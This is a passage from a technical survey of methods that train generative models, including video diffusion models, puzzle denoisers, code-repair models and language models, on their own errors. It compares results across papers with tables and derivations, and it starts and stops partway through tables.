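| Guo and colleagues, 15 seconds | Fall in visual quality, first to last 5 seconds | 1.73 | 4.08 |
| Liu and colleagues, 30 seconds | Change in imaging quality, first to last 5 seconds | 5.59 | 1.66 |
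| Wang and colleagues, 50 seconds | Quality of the first fifth minus that of the whole video | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Each model does better in one comparison, and they tie in the third. The comparisons use different measures and prompts, and SkyReels-V2 generates long segments in many denoising steps, while Self Forcing generates short chunks in a few. These results therefore cannot show whether training on noise or on self-generated history works better.

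### Resampling Forcing: simulated errors, real targets

Guo and colleagues' method, Resampling Forcing, trains without a teacher. It puts the model's own errors into the history but keeps the history close enough to the real video for the real next frame to remain a usable target.

1. The procedure picks a noise level $t_s$ between 0 and 1 and mixes each real frame $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, giving $(1-t_s)x+t_s\epsilon$.
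2. The current model denoises the first mixture. The result resembles the real frame but contains the model's errors.
3. The model denoises the next mixture with that flawed frame as its history, and so on to the end of the video, so that errors can build up from frame to frame.
4. The model then trains to denoise the real frames, with the flawed ones as history. No gradient flows back through the first three steps.

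At noise level $t_s=0$, the history is the real video and the method reduces to teacher forcing. A high $t_s$ lets the history drift away from the original video, and the model then learns to ignore the history. Guo and colleagues favour moderate values, with a median of 0.375 under their settings. They first train for 10,000 steps with teacher forcing, because the model can't learn anything useful from the errors it makes while untrained.

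Their ablation is the most direct comparison of noise and self-generated history in video. They trained one version with small Gaussian noise on the history, one with each history frame resampled separately, and one with the full procedure. They scored the versions on VBench, a set of automatic tests for video.

| History in training | Temporal quality | Visual quality | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
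| Real frames with Gaussian noise | 87.15 | 61.90 | 21.44 |
| Frames resampled separately | 88.01 | 62.51 | 24.51 |
| Frames resampled in sequence | 90.46 | 64.25 | 25.26 |

Training on self-generated errors did better than training on noise on all three measures. Most of the gain in temporal and visual quality appeared only when the errors could accumulate from one frame to the next. The table gives no margins of error and covers only one type of noise, so a better-tuned noise level might narrow the gap.

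Over 15 seconds, the full model's visual quality fell only from 64.7 to 64.0. But it had trained on 15-second videos, three times as long as those Self Forcing trained on, which probably explains part of its stability.

### What a resampled history leaks

In *OneFixer*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that a resampled history only approximates the one the model produces when it generates a video. Each resampled frame starts from a mixture that still contains the true frame, which hides errors the model would make without it. The sampler also differs, because Guo and colleagues resample the history in one denoising step to save time but generate videos in 32 steps.

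Jeon and colleagues work on a task where the model can train on its own mistakes instead of a stand-in for them. Driving simulators render street scenes from a 3D reconstruction, which leaves holes and smears in the images. OneFixer repairs the images chunk by chunk, with a single denoising step for each chunk. The damaged rendering shows where the road and the cars are, so errors in earlier output frames do not change what the next frame should contain. The model can therefore train on its own complete rollouts and still use the real frame as its target.

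They compared three histories on the Waymo driving dataset and kept the rest of the training recipe largely unchanged. FVD measures the distance between real and generated videos as a whole, LPIPS measures the visible difference from the true frame, and FVMD measures the difference in motion. Lower scores are better on all three metrics.

| History in training | FVD | LPIPS | FVMD |
|---|---|---|---|
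| Real frames | 6.9 | 0.123 | 210 |
| Real frames, noised and denoised again | 9.0 | 0.158 | 189 |
| The model's own rollout | 5.8 | 0.117 | 158 |

Training on the model's own rollout gave the best results on all three measures. Training on resampled frames improved motion compared with real frames but was worse on the other two measures, so training on the wrong kind of error can be worse than training on none. The result supports the objection for models that repair renderings in one step. It is weaker evidence about Guo and colleagues' model, which generates its scenes from noise and has no rendering to keep a free rollout close to the real video.

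### In-Context Forcing: noise on the model's own history

Training can also combine noise with self-generated history. *In-Context Forcing* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps Self Forcing's rollouts and distribution-matching loss, but argues that a clean history encourages the model to copy. When the current frame is still mostly noise, the easiest way to fill in its details is to take them from the previous frame, so the video hardly moves.

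Yang and colleagues' model receives recent frames with more noise than older ones. If the current frame is at the fourth noise level, the frame before it appears at the third, the one before that at the second, and older frames appear clean. As the current frame becomes clearer, so does its history. When they instead gave the whole history the same noise level as the current frame, too little information survived and the videos became inconsistent.

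| Method | Overall score, short / 30 seconds | Amount of motion, short / 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 83.95 / 80.44 | 63 / 52.5 |
| Rolling Forcing | 83.03 / 82.40 | 43 / 40.6 |
| In-Context Forcing | 84.34 / 82.97 | 72 / 86.4 |

The gains in overall score are much smaller than the gains in motion, and an increase in motion does not always mean that the motion is better. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one method more than doubled the amount of movement but made quality worse.

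One ablation separates the effect of training from the effect of the sampler. Adding noise to the history only during generation, with Self Forcing's weights unchanged, raised the motion score from 63.3 to 65.3. Training with the noised history raised it to 71.9.

### Clean Forcing: the model as its own expert

Wang and colleagues give a video model something close to DAgger's expert by using the same model with a clean history. They freeze the original weights and train a set of added weights, called the corrector, whose size is 0.4% of the model's.

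The procedure takes a chunk from a video that has drifted and adds noise to get $z$. The frozen model predicts a velocity $v$ from $z$ with a clean history $h_{\text{clean}}$, and this prediction is the target. The model with the corrector predicts a velocity $v_\phi$ from the same $z$ with the drifted history $h_{\text{gen}}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert v_\phi(z,h_{\text{gen}})-v(z,h_{\text{clean}})\rVert^2}{\lVert v(z,h_{\text{clean}})-v(z,h_{\text{gen}})\rVert^2}\right].$$

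A corrector that does nothing scores 1, and one that cancels the effect of the drifted history scores 0. Because the target belongs to the chunk that the model generated, it avoids the mismatch between the running and sitting dogs. When Wang and colleagues started from the real video's frame instead, the frame sometimes came from a different scene than the history, and drift increased.

The clean histories can be real videos or five-second clips generated by the base model. The base model denoises all the frames of a clip together, and these clips do not drift. After a first round of training, the procedure generates new videos with the corrector switched on and adds them to the data. It also penalises a correction that causes errors in the following chunk.

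The table shows drift over 50 seconds, by the same measure as before, and average image quality.

| Model | Drift | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +11.27 | 44.8 |
| Base model, noise added to the history in generation | +12.05 | 49.1 |
| Clean Forcing, no real videos | +1.65 | 66.9 |
| Clean Forcing, with 40 real clips | −0.16 | 67.0 |

The base model had already been through a short round of Diffusion Forcing, which trains on noised histories, and it still drifted. But that round used only 300 synthetic clips, and SkyReels-V2, which had far more training of this kind, drifts by only 1.00. BAgger, which retrains a whole model on its own rollouts, also started from a model trained with Diffusion Forcing and cut its drift from 7.34 to 3.57 on a different set of prompts. Neither experiment includes a version given the same amount of extra training on noised histories, so we can't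 tell how much of the gains came from using the model's own errors instead of random noise.

Human raters preferred the last 10 seconds of Clean Forcing's videos to Self Forcing's in 83.9% of comparisons. They preferred Clean Forcing to SkyReels-V2 in 42.7% of comparisons, which is not significantly different from an even split.

### Re-noising the model's own prediction

Drift can also occur within a single image or grid as the denoiser works on it over many passes. Drozdova and colleagues studied this with puzzles, where a program can check every answer. They represent each Sudoku cell as nine numbers, 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, and add Gaussian noise. Standard sampling often produced grids that had a clear digit in every cell but broke the rules of Sudoku.

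Their remedy, self-correction training, has four steps:

1. The procedure adds noise to a valid grid $x$ at a random level.
2. The network predicts the clean grid. Its prediction $\bar{x}$ may contain errors or blends of several digits.
3. The procedure adds fresh noise to $\bar{x}$ at a lower level.
4. The network reads the result and predicts the original grid $x$.

The total loss is the squared error of the last prediction plus $\lambda=0.1$ times the ordinary denoising loss. The digits given in the puzzle stay fixed throughout. Drozdova and colleagues estimate that each training step takes $(4+3\lambda)/3$, or about 1.43, times as much compute as a step of ordinary training. The extra compute goes to one additional run of the model without gradients and to the ordinary loss, which is computed on a tenth of the batch. Generation takes the same amount of compute as before.

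They also prove what an ideal network learns from this mixture. For an input $y$ at a given noise level, let $p_{\text{own}}(y)$ be the density of $y$ among re-noised predictions and $m_{\text{own}}(y)$ the average of the original grids behind it. Let $p_{\text{real}}$ and $m_{\text{real}}$ be the same quantities for noised real grids. The best output is

$$f^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{own}}(y)\,m_{\text{own}}(y)+\lambda\,p_{\text{real}}(y)\,m_{\text{real}}(y)}{p_{\text{own}}(y)+\lambda\,p_{\text{real}}(y)}.$$

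This is the continuous version of the Bayes formula for text. If $y$ is equally common in both sets, the average associated with the model's own predictions gets 91% of the weight.

Standard samplers are designed for a network that outputs $m_{\text{real}}$, but the formula implies that after self-correction training the network outputs $m_{\text{own}}$ instead. This should matter little when a puzzle has one solution, because the correct grid is the right target for any damaged version of it. If many grids are valid, however, $m_{\text{own}}$ can be a blend of several.

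### Results depend on the sampler

The standard sampler, DDPM, does not simply adopt the network's prediction. If the current noisy grid is $y$, with the clean part scaled by $a$, and the next grid has scale $a'$, DDPM centres the next grid on

$$a'\bar{x}+B\,(y-a\bar{x}),$$

where $B$ depends on the noise schedule. The second term carries part of the current grid forward, including its wrong digits. Drozdova and colleagues tested a sampler without this term, Tweedie reprojection, which adds fresh noise to the prediction and forgets the rest. They also tested Euler, which adds no noise during sampling, and two versions of Euler–Maruyama, one with constant noise and one with noise that fades towards the end.

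Each cell gives the percentage of valid answers before and after self-correction training. The Sudoku puzzles in the first column start with 21 digits filled in, and those in the second are harder and have a unique solution. The 14-queens and Latin-square boards are generated from scratch.

| Sampler | Sudoku | Sudoku-Extreme | 14 queens | Latin squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 31 → 87 | 5 → 22 | 6 → 26 | 87 → 92 |
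| Euler | 20 → 79 | 4 → 22 | 4 → 14 | 75 → 64 |
| Euler–Maruyama, constant noise | 21 → 82 | 4 → 21 | 4 → 22 | 79 → 78 |
| Euler–Maruyama, fading noise | 81 → 98 | 18 → 53 | 15 → 47 | 99 → 100 |
| Tweedie reprojection | 95 → 98 | 26 → 49 | 25 → 35 | 100 → 98 |

On ordinary Sudoku, a better sampler helped more than better training. Tweedie reprojection raised the score of the model trained without self-correction from 31% to 95%, while self-correction training with the DDPM sampler reached 87%. Without self-correction, DDPM stayed near 30% even with 5,000 passes, because the model had learned the rules but the sampler kept early mistakes. On Sudoku-Extreme, the better sampler was not enough, and self-correction training roughly doubled the best score.

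The training hurt results in a few cases, most clearly with Euler on Latin squares, where the outputs also ended up more than three times as far from exact symbols as before. Blending several valid answers could explain this, but it should also have hurt results on 14 queens, where scores rose. On graph connectivity, where the task is to work out which points in a graph are linked, the score with fading noise fell from 94% to 88%.

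Training on a single target per example did not make the model's samples repetitive. In 500,000 samples with fading noise, the original model produced 20.0% of the 365,596 solutions to the 14-queens problem and the self-corrected model produced 44.8%, with equal coverage of solutions inside and outside the training set.

The pattern also held when the cells were small images of handwritten digits. Self-correction raised DDPM's score from 1% to 39%, and Tweedie reprojection's from 42% to 78%, in one training run each. The results may differ for photographs. Drozdova and colleagues warn that a sampler that discards the current state could lose fine detail missing from the prediction.

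### Random digits against the model's own errors

Drozdova and colleagues also trained versions of the Sudoku model on grids with random digits in 20% or 40% of the cells. The results are for an early checkpoint, with 500 passes.

| Training | DDPM | Tweedie reprojection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.5% | 99.2% |
| Random digits in 20% of cells | 64.0% | 99.6% |
| Random digits in 40% of cells | 56.6% | 99.1% |
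| Own predictions | 78.2% | 99.1% |

Random digits gave about two thirds of the improvement, and the model's own predictions added another 14 points. Sudoku has only nine symbols, which favours random errors. Extra Gaussian noise on the input gave little improvement. With Tweedie reprojection, the choice of errors made no difference because almost every grid was already correct.

Re-noised predictions still only approximate what the sampler produces. In one test, Drozdova and colleagues counted how often the network's prediction was valid but DDPM's next step made it invalid. By this measure, re-noised predictions were 3.4 to 6.8 times closer to real sampling states than ordinary training examples.

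Training on the states from real sampling trajectories did not improve on the one-step method. Unrolling several predictions in a row made training from scratch unstable, so Drozdova and colleagues started from a finished model and trained it on 16-step DDPM trajectories. It solved 78% of the 21-digit puzzles, compared with 31% for standard training and 87% for the one-step method. SUNDAE's third round of drafting brought no gain either. Letting errors build up did help Guo and colleagues, perhaps because a video model never returns to a finished frame, while a Sudoku denoiser processes the whole grid in every pass and has many chances to remove a mistake before it spreads.

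## Models that revise complete answers and programs

A language model can also revise an answer or program after finishing it. It reads the complete text and usually writes a new version from left to right, which may be longer or shorter. Researchers can often check the result automatically, for example by running a program's tests. Their experiments also include human errors, which denoisers rarely have to correct.

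### Break-It-Fix-It

Yasunaga and Liang (2021), in *Break-It-Fix-It*, trained a model to repair Python code that the language's parser rejects. They had 3 million working snippets and 38,000 broken ones from public repositories, but no corrected versions of the broken ones. Earlier repair models had learned from working code with random or hand-designed damage. Break-It-Fix-It starts the same way, then trains a fixer, which repairs code, alongside a breaker, which damages it:

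1. The fixer trains on working code after a random procedure drops, inserts or replaces one to three tokens.
2. The fixer tries to repair 23,000 of the real broken snippets, and the parser identifies the successful repairs.
3. The breaker trains on these pairs in reverse, so it learns to turn working code into code with realistic errors.
4. The breaker damages more working code, and the procedure keeps only the results that the parser rejects.
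5. The fixer trains on the pairs from steps 2 and 4, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

On the other 15,000 broken snippets, the fixer repaired 62.0% after training on random damage and 90.5% after two cycles. Further training on random damage for the same number of rounds raised the repair rate only to about 63%. A repair counted if the code parsed and the fixer had changed fewer than five tokens, so the test did not check whether the program did what its author wanted.

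The improvement depended on how often random edits produce the error in question.

| Error | Random damage only | Break-It-Fix-It |
|---|---|---|
| Missing colon | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Unclosed parenthesis inside another pair | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| Unexpected indent | 24.6% | 88.4% |
| Redundant pair of parentheses | 13.8% | 89.4% |

Dropping one token at random often removes a colon, but adding a redundant pair of parentheses takes two matching insertions, which almost never happen by chance.

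The realistic errors in this experiment were human errors. The fixer never trained on its own failed repairs, because the parser discarded them. The result therefore supports training an editor on the kind of errors it will receive, which are the model's own only when it edits its own output. Most of the gain came without the breaker, since a fixer trained on the real broken code alone reached 88.6%. The breaker helped more when real examples were scarce. With a tenth of the broken snippets, it raised the score from 78.5% to 86.7%.

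### Bugs written by models

Models now write much of the code that needs repair, and their bugs differ from simple artificial ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had twelve models review 42 hardware designs. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 bugs that a language model had made while writing the designs, but only 9 of 504 from a single artificial change. They also rejected about 22% of the correct designs, so false alarms were a much bigger problem than missed bugs of either kind.

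Bugs that a model writes on request can differ from the ones it makes by accident. *BugPilot* (2025) compared bugs that a coding agent was told to insert with bugs that it caused while adding a feature. The deliberate bugs lacked variety and were usually much simpler than real ones. The accidental bugs were the hardest to repair for all three models tested.

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) use self-play to train a seven-billion-parameter model, which alternates between adding bugs to working programs and repairing them. The model earns a reward for creating a bug that only some of its repair attempts fix, and for any repair that passes the tests. The reward does not require the bugs to be realistic. During training, the model got better at repairing its own bugs, but its results on realistic bugs rose and then fell, especially on those that people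 had written or edited.

The remedy, anchoring, uses 900 reference bugs. The model sometimes repairs these instead of its own bugs, and it earns extra reward for writing bugs that resemble them. Mixing in the reference bugs alone raised the average repair rate from 29.1% to 29.5%, the similarity reward alone raised it to 30.9%, and the two together raised it to 36.1%. The next table gives repair rates on four versions of the same 127 programming tasks.

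| Training | Bugs inserted by people | Model errors edited by people | Errors by Qwen | Errors by gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| Anchored to human bugs | 67.5% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| Anchored to all four kinds | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

The Qwen errors are the closest to the fixer's own, because the fixer started as a copy of the same Qwen model. Before any training, it repaired only 7.1% of them. They may be hard to repair largely because Qwen's programs were failed attempts at the whole task, whereas people inserted their bugs into a working solution with one to four small edits. Even GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, repaired only 20% of Qwen's errors when it could not see the test results, compared with 68% of the human bugs. With the test results, it repaired 45% of Qwen's errors.

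Reusing a model's failures is one way to keep its real mistakes in the training data. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) turns the broken code left by an unsuccessful repair into a new repair task, and calls the bugs in that code "higher-order bugs".

### Why fixed correction examples failed

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that get a second attempt at a problem without feedback on whether the first was right. They collected first and second attempts at competition mathematics from Gemini 1.5 Flash and used them to fine-tune the model. Their fine-tuning methods included STaR, which kept the examples in which the model had corrected a wrong answer, and Pair-SFT, which paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. The table shows results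 on 500 new problems, including results for SCoRe, the reinforcement-learning method that Kumar and colleagues developed in response.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with pairs of right answers added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
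| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Pair-SFT mainly taught the model to stop changing right answers to wrong ones. When the researchers added examples in which both answers were right, the model stopped correcting wrong answers altogether. They call this "behaviour collapse" because the model settles into giving its best first answer and making no real change to it.

The other cause was that the wrong answers in the training data came from the original model, but fine-tuning changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. As Pair-SFT training continued, the model became better at correcting the stored answers and worse at correcting its own new ones.

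In programming too, Pair-SFT helped a model repair another model's work but not its own. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro and gave it wrong programs written by PaLM 2 to repair. Pair-SFT raised its success rate from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the models revised their own programs on HumanEval, the one trained with Pair-SFT scored 1.8 points lower on its second attempt than on its first, while the one trained with SCoRe scored 12.2 points higher.

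### How SCoRe trains revision

SCoRe trains with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the current model writes both attempts and an automatic checker scores them. The model therefore trains on its current errors, but on-policy training alone does not stop it from learning to repeat its first answer. This happened when Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts, because a good first answer left unchanged earns as much reward on the training problems as a successful correction.

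They therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It cannot succeed by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to make useful changes. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

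$$r_2+\alpha\,(r_2-r_1),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, ideally above 1. With $\alpha=2$, correcting a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right one earns 1, and spoiling a right one costs 2.

On mathematics, the original model's score fell by 11.2 points between attempts, while the score of the model trained with SCoRe rose by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The SCoRe model had fewer wrong answers to correct, but it corrected 14.5% of them, compared with just under 10% for the original model.

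The gain between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the progress bonus, differences of about ten problems each. None of the experiments isolates the effect of where the errors come from, because SCoRe differs from Pair-SFT in its reward as well as in using the model's current mistakes.

Newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before giving a final answer, also tend to keep their first answers. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight of these models and found that most of their reflections after a first answer confirmed it. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

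### Artificial mistakes that worked

Well-chosen artificial errors can teach a model to correct mistakes without a reward signal. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.2, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small left-to-right models from scratch on computer-generated school maths problems. Each solution calculates a series of quantities, some of which depend on others. Before some of the correct steps, the researchers inserted the start of a wrong step and then a marker retracting it. A model trained on this text can retract its own wrong step while generating a solution, then continue.

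The experiments compared three rules for choosing the wrong step and varied how often one was inserted. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained on more mistakes saw fewer problems. The table gives average accuracy over tests of varying difficulty. A model trained on data without mistakes scored 91.8%.

| Inserted step | 5% rate | 10% rate | 20% rate | 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
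| A quantity that cannot be calculated yet | 93.3% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| A step from later in the same solution | 94.1% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| Any quantity not yet in the solution | 91.0% | 92.6% | 93.5% | 88.9% |

The best rule drew each mistake uniformly at random from the quantities that were not ready to calculate, a small set of plausible errors instead of a whole vocabulary. The rule also matches how these models fail, since Part 2.1 of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found that their mistakes come mainly from wrongly treating a quantity as necessary or ready to calculate.

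Steps from later in the solution are easier to obtain because this doesn't require working out which quantities depend on which. They worked well at low rates but failed badly at 50%, probably because some later steps could already have been calculated, so the training text contained retractions of steps that were not wrong.

Training on mistakes did not make the models error-prone. Even with a 20% rate of inserted mistakes, they retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. The timing of this training mattered more. Adding a small set of trained weights to a finished model raised the average to 92.9% at best, compared with 96.2% for training on the same kind of mistakes from the start. Further training of the whole model worked, but needed as much data as the original training.

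Detection was easier to learn than correction, as in the work on remasking. A lightly trained detector correctly judged 99% of possible steps but recognised only about 60% of the mistakes the model actually made. On one set of hard problems, redoing the flagged steps raised accuracy from 78% to 80%, while training on inserted mistakes raised it to 95%.

### Artificial mistakes that failed

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results from fine-tuning existing models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by a statement that it was a mistake and then the correct step. Accuracy rose by less than five points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for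 two of the three models and not at all for the third.

The researchers designed the multiplication errors to imitate mistakes that such models make, like forgetting a carry. In 10,000 draws, their procedure exactly reproduced 95% to 99% of a sample of real errors. The models still recognised artificial errors far more often than errors made by a copy of the same model trained only on clean solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of the copy's errors. On multiplication, the figures for Gemma 3 were 83% and 20%. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the real multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, often flagging a mistake and then repeating the same wrong step.

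Wu and colleagues conclude that training errors must match a model's mistakes in the contexts where it makes them, not just cover the same set of errors. This conclusion fits the Bayes formula for an ideal editor. But recognition may also have fallen because the model cannot check the steps where its own errors occur. Those are the steps where its calculation fails, whereas an artificial error can land on any step, including many that the model would get right. Wu and colleagues did not train a version on the models' own errors, so their experiment cannot show how much a closer match would help.

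Differences in training and task may also explain why Ye and colleagues got different results. They trained from scratch on far more text, and found that light fine-tuning brought little improvement. Their problems also removed most of the difficulty of arithmetic, so a model could check a step by looking back to see whether it already had the quantities it needed.

### Own errors and supplied errors

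To test whether a model treats its own mistakes differently, an experimenter can present the same mistake as the model's or as someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted errors either into the model's unfinished reply or into the user's message. If $A_{\text{own}}$ and $A_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of correct final answers in the two cases, the "blind spot" is

$$1-\frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}.$$

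Fourteen models without special training in reasoning often failed to correct errors in their own replies that they could correct in a user's message. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, most of them not about mathematics, reduced the blind spot by 76.0% on mostly mathematical tests. Models trained for reasoning had little or no blind spot.

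However, these errors were inserted rather than made by the models. When Tsui attributed models' real mistakes to a user, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The label therefore explains a small part of their failure to correct natural errors. The rest may be because the models did not know the right answer.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, repeated a model's wrong claim word for word in a message labeled as coming from the user, a tool or a memory store. In ten of twelve settings, at least one of these labels significantly raised the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's earlier reasoning, so the conditions differed in repetition as well as labeling. In a control experiment on one model, part of the effect came from setting the claim apart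 from the other text and part from the label. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so more explicit rejections did not mean more correct answers.

### Implications for denoisers

The results of Break-It-Fix-It apply most directly to denoisers, because its fixer is a denoiser trained with an ordinary supervised loss. The parser selects the examples, but the training uses no reward. Training on the mistakes that Ye and colleagues insert needs no reward either. Their method suggests a compromise between random noise and the model's own mistakes that takes little compute, in which a denoiser's random replacements come from a short list of plausible errors. The denoiser would not need their retraction marker, because it can overwrite a wrong token.

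Kumar and colleagues' finding about outdated errors also applies to supervised training, where it supports generating new drafts with the current network, as DMax does, rather than reusing drafts stored from an earlier version. The collapse after adding pairs of right answers resembles what happened to SCOPE when its loss covered every position, although a denoiser's loss can weight wrong tokens more heavily without using a reward.

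SCoRe's large gains between attempts come from training with a checker and a bonus for improvement, so they are not evidence that a denoiser would gain as much from supervised training on its own drafts. Rewards have an advantage over supervised training when a problem has many good answers, because a correct revision can receive a reward even if it differs from the reference text.

Labels showing who wrote the text probably don't explain preservation bias. In a chat, markers separate the model's words from the user's, but a masked model's committed tokens have nothing to distinguish them from the original tokens in the same answer. If the model keeps its own errors more often than random ones, the cause must be the tokens and their context.

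## Risks of training on self-generated errors

A model that trains on its own drafts usually has to restore the original text, even when the draft has become a different but equally good text. In that case the original is the wrong target, a problem researchers first encountered in 2015 in models that write from left to right.

### Scheduled sampling and Huszár's objection

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed a way to prepare left-to-right models for their own mistakes. In ordinary training, such a model predicts each word of a real text from the real words before it. Under scheduled sampling, at each position the model reads the real previous word with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise reads a word it has just sampled itself. The target is the next real word in both cases. Training starts with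 $\varepsilon$ near 1 and gradually lowers it, because an untrained model's samples are close to random.

An early test on image captions compared a model's own errors with words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. BLEU-4 and CIDEr both score a caption by its overlap with captions that people wrote.

| Previous words in training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Real words only | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Real words mixed with random ones | 29.2 | 90.9 |
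| Real words mixed with the model's own | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| The model's own words only | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Mixing the model's own words into training helped more than mixing in random ones, but the margins were small and Bengio and colleagues report no error bars. Training only on the model's own words produced very poor captions. It also failed on sentence parsing, where most sentences have a single correct answer, so ambiguous targets cannot be the whole explanation. The nonsense that the model generates early in training probably caused much of the harm.

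Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that the training objective of scheduled sampling can itself favor the wrong distribution. Suppose the data consist of "AA" and "BB", half each, and training always replaces the first letter with the model's own sample. The sample is A or B with equal probability, regardless of the real pair, but the target is still the real pair's second letter. After an A, the target is therefore A half the time and B half the time. The best predictor ignores the first letter and gives A and B a probability of one half each. Half of the pairs this model generates are "AB" or "BA", which never occur in the data.

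Keeping some real words reduces the error but does not remove it. Let $P$ be the true distribution. Once the model has learned how often each first letter occurs, its best prediction for the second is

$$Q(x_2\mid x_1)=\varepsilon\,P(x_2\mid x_1)+(1-\varepsilon)\,P(x_2).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the two letters match with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so a quarter of the outputs are still impossible pairs. More data and a larger network would not help, because this prediction minimizes the loss.

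Scheduled sampling still contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. Huszár guessed that training had stopped well before it reached this optimum, and that the improvement came from a lucky combination of early stopping, restarts and the schedule for $\varepsilon$. The image may also have helped, since it provides much information about the next word regardless of the previous one.

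### When denoisers share the flaw

Huszár analysed only left-to-right models, so applying his objection to denoisers is an inference. The flaw he described should appear when a draft contains little information about the reference, which happens when masking hides most of the text.

In the "AA" and "BB" example, if masking hides both letters, a model that fills them independently writes "AA", "AB", "BA" and "BB" equally often, whatever the reference was. An editor trained only on such drafts learns to give A and B a probability of one half at each position. If it samples from these probabilities, it turns a correct "AA" into a mismatched pair half the time. If masking leaves one letter visible, that letter determines the other, so the draft is always correct and the editor learns to leave it unchanged.

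LLaDA's masking rule mixes these cases. Averaged over all masking rates, it hides both letters in a third of the examples, one letter in a third and neither in a third. Out of 24 examples, eight have both letters hidden. Two of those eight produce the draft "AA", one with the reference "AA" and one with "BB". The other 16 examples produce "AA" eight times, always correctly. Nine of the ten "AA" drafts are therefore correct, so an ideal editor that reads "AA" gives A a probability of nine tenths at each position, and most decoding rules would keep both letters.

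The draft "AB" is harder to repair. It arises only when both letters were hidden, so its reference is "AA" or "BB" equally often. The editor learns to detect the error but again gives "A" and "B" a probability of one half each at each position. These probabilities are correct by Bayes' rule, but because the editor uses them to overwrite the positions independently, it can write "AB" or "BA" again.

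Keeping real text around the draft limits the problem. With SCOPE's settings, drafted tokens make up only about 15% of the text on average. Yu and colleagues tested several parts of this method separately, but not the amount of masking. A prompt can also partly limit the problem, because a maths problem determines the answer, though not the wording, even when masking hides the entire solution.

Another safeguard is to give heavily masked examples less weight. ProSeCo's factor of $1/t$ makes a draft from a fully masked text count a tenth as much as one from a text with 10% masking. This weighting beat constant weights in molecule tests, and Schiff and colleagues found that multiplying it by 0.1 or 10 had little effect. The tests do not show that fewer wrong targets caused the improvement, since heavily masked examples are harder in other ways too. Less masking is not always better, because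 excluding masking rates below 10% improved the results when they fine-tuned LLaDA.

### Letting an expert correct the draft

A more direct remedy is to choose the target after seeing the draft, as DAgger's expert does. *From Denoising to Refining* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for ReDiff, a model that writes detailed image captions. ReDiff starts from LLaDA-V, a masked diffusion model that accepts images as input, and is trained in two stages.

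The synthetic stage uses 260,000 pairs of images and texts. The procedure replaces some tokens at random, with a probability of 10%, and also uses captions into which people had inserted factual errors. The draft stage then works with the model's own mistakes:

1. The model writes complete captions in 16, 32 or 128 passes, so that the drafts contain the errors of both fast and slow generation.
2. OpenAI's model o4-mini receives the image, the draft and a reference caption, and corrects errors of grammar and fact in the draft.
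3. ReDiff reads the draft and learns to predict the corrected wording. The loss covers only the segments that o4-mini changed.

A sensible draft can therefore stay as it is, even where it differs from the reference. Restricting the loss also avoids rewarding the model for keeping errors the expert missed. But it gives the model no practice at keeping correct words, which matters because ReDiff overwrites every visible token in every pass. Ji and colleagues mix in some data from the synthetic stage, whose loss does cover correct tokens.

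The table gives scores for overall caption quality, as judged by GPT-4o, at three generation speeds.

| Training | 1 token per pass | 4 tokens per pass | 8 tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
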